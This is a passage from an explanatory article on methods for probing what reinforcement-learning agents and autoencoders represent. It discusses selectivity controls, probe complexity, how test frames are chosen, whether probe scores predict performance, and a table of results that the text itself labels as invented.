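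Selectivity could bias a comparison between an agent and an autoencoder. Arbitrary labels should be easier to memorise from a code that keeps the whole frame than from an agent's layer that has dropped the scenery. The autoencoder would then have lower selectivity even if the concept were equally accessible in both. Reporting accuracy on both the concept and the arbitrary labels, and not only the difference, makes this visible.

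### From accessibility to use

Lovering and colleagues tested separately whether the agent could use the concepts. For each concept, they set up 100 boards in which the agent would win if it made the expected moves and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win, but in 25% of the tests on dead cells, it still wasted moves on these cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

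Passing such a test shows that the whole agent can act on a concept, but not that it relies on the features the probe found. The search began to pass before the network did when choosing moves on its own, so the network may have contributed little to some early successes. Lovering and colleagues say they did not test whether failing to recognise a concept on a board leads to mistakes in using it.

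Interventions can also mislead. The full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes the warning "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If two groups of units both carry the ball's position, erasing the direction that a probe found in one group may leave the agent's play unchanged, because the other group still supplies the position. A new probe fitted after the erasure would show that the position is still there.

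### Simple and powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, because adding a hidden layer made their probe only 0.1 points more accurate but 21.6 points better at memorising. They also point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from features that have lost no information. Given the autoencoder's code for a Sokoban board, such a probe could learn to solve the puzzle, and we would learn nothing about the agent from its high score.

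A linear probe can miss a concept that is present, which is a reason to use more powerful probes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took CartPole's exact state and mixed its variables with a reversible nonlinear function. Linear probes did poorly on the mixed variables, while nonlinear probes recovered the state with an R-squared of 1. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction can mix variables in the same way, so a low linear score alone can't show that its code has lost a concept.

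Reporting both linear and nonlinear probes addresses both concerns, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* includes probes of several sizes. In one case in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the linear score was not low because the probe was restricted to weighted sums. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the next step is to run it on raw observations and a random encoder. Equal scores there would mean that most of the probe's accuracy comes from its own computation rather than from what the encoder learned.

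Shrinking a nonlinear probe can also make it more selective. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points and accuracy fell by only 0.1. Training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective too, because general rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

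### Which frames to test on

Objects are related differently in images from a trained agent than in images from a random one. A good Pong player keeps the paddle level with the ball. If the ball's height has a standard deviation of 24 pixels and the paddle is typically off by 3, the paddle's height alone predicts the ball's with an R-squared of 0.98. An autoencoder could therefore encode the much larger paddle, omit the ball, and still get a near-perfect score for the ball's height. On frames from random play, where the paddle moves independently of the ball, the same encoding would score close to zero.

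Random play also leaves gaps in the data. In the simulated tower, an agent pressing buttons at random would rarely reach the floors with keys. A skilled agent seldom gets into the situations it has learned to avoid. If a concept occurs in one frame in 1,000, a test set of 10,000 frames contains about ten examples, and missing one lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

Studies differ in how they choose frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider collected 1,000 test episodes with random actions designed to reach a wide range of states. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained their image codes on frames from an agent that had learned to stack blocks, then reused the codes for lifting and pushing. The constructed Hex boards make rare concepts common and remove accidental correlations between them, but Lovering and colleagues concede that such boards may never occur in the agent's own games. Separate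 scores for random, skilled and constructed frames would show whether a conclusion depends on which frames were used.

The split between training and test frames also matters, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept each episode entirely in one set or the other. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* includes a stricter test that holds out whole tasks.

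### Do probe scores predict performance?

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether probes can identify features from which an agent will learn well. They trained encoders on frames from nine Atari games, mainly to predict their own future features, and then froze them. One linear probe predicted whether a reward occurred in the current state, and another predicted a fully trained agent's action. They also trained new agents on the frozen encoders for 100,000 steps, which took 8 to 12 hours per agent, compared with ten minutes to run a probe.

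Encoders with better reward-probe scores generally produced better agents, and the rank correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The encoder with the lowest reward F1, 0.53, produced agents whose average game score was 24% of the way from random to human play, compared with 96% for the encoder with the highest F1, 0.70. For the action probe, the paper reports weaker correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 with two summaries of the game scores. The paper's text mentions seven setups, but its table lists nine. Recalculating from all nine gives correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 for the reward probe and 0.63 and 0.53 for the action probe.

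The nine setups use variations of one type of training, and none uses an autoencoder, so the result may not extend to comparisons between very different encoders. Zhang and colleagues also note that the reward probe can't rank encoders if the task is so easy that a random encoder succeeds.

Studies from 2026 examined related links in other settings, with mixed results, but did not repeat the Atari experiment. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a score, computed without a probe, that measures whether scenes with similar features also call for similar robot movements. Across 12 robot models, the score correlated with success in simulated tasks (correlation of 0.72).

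In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a case where probes did not predict performance. Four versions of a block-pushing system differed by at most 0.03 in R-squared on probes for the state and actions, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The system plans by choosing actions whose predicted outcome has a code close to the goal's code. A probe can give a large weight to a unit that varies little, but that unit barely affects the distance between codes. The Atari agents learned new layers on top of the frozen encoder and could reweight its units, which may be why probes predicted their performance better.

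More accurate information doesn't always improve control. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities to one CartPole system, the probe's velocity error fell from 11% to 2% of the shuffled control's error, but the reward changed little. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly reports that the model version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 90% of attempts, while one saved an epoch earlier succeeded in 98%.

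### A hypothetical set of results

The scores in this table are invented. They are accuracies in a maze where each concept is true half the time, so guessing gives 0.50. Every network receives one frame, the agent has no memory, and all the encoders have the same architecture and 256 units. Each score is an average over five training runs, which typically differ by about 0.02.

| Features | Door in view, linear | Door in view, nonlinear | Agent will turn left, linear | Agent will turn left, nonlinear |
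|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Random encoder | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Agent | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Supervised encoder | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Training the agent made doors more accessible, since the agent's linear score is 0.17 above the random encoder's. But the autoencoder's score matched the agent's to within the variation between runs. The scores are therefore not evidence that doors are more accessible in the agent's network than in the autoencoder, or that the improvement required learning to act.

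The agent's features predict left turns far better than the autoencoder's code or the random encoder's features do. This supports the conclusions that the coming turn is more accessible in the agent's network and that training made it so. The autoencoder's code still contains information about the turn, since a nonlinear probe reaches 0.74 on it. The same probe reaches only about 0.60 on raw observations and on the random encoder's features, so it can't easily work out the turn by itself.

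These conclusions depend on the reference scores. If the random encoder had scored 0.83 for left turns, the architecture would explain nearly all of the agent's result. If the autoencoder had scored 0.83, something visible, such as a door on the left, might be enough to predict the turn. A supervised score of 0.60 would suggest that the agent received information missing from the frame, or that the supervised encoder had too few labels.

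None of these scores shows that the agent uses either concept. Interventions like those on the Sokoban agent might show that the probe direction for "left" affects the agent's turns while the one for "door" has no effect on its actions, even though the door probe scored higher.
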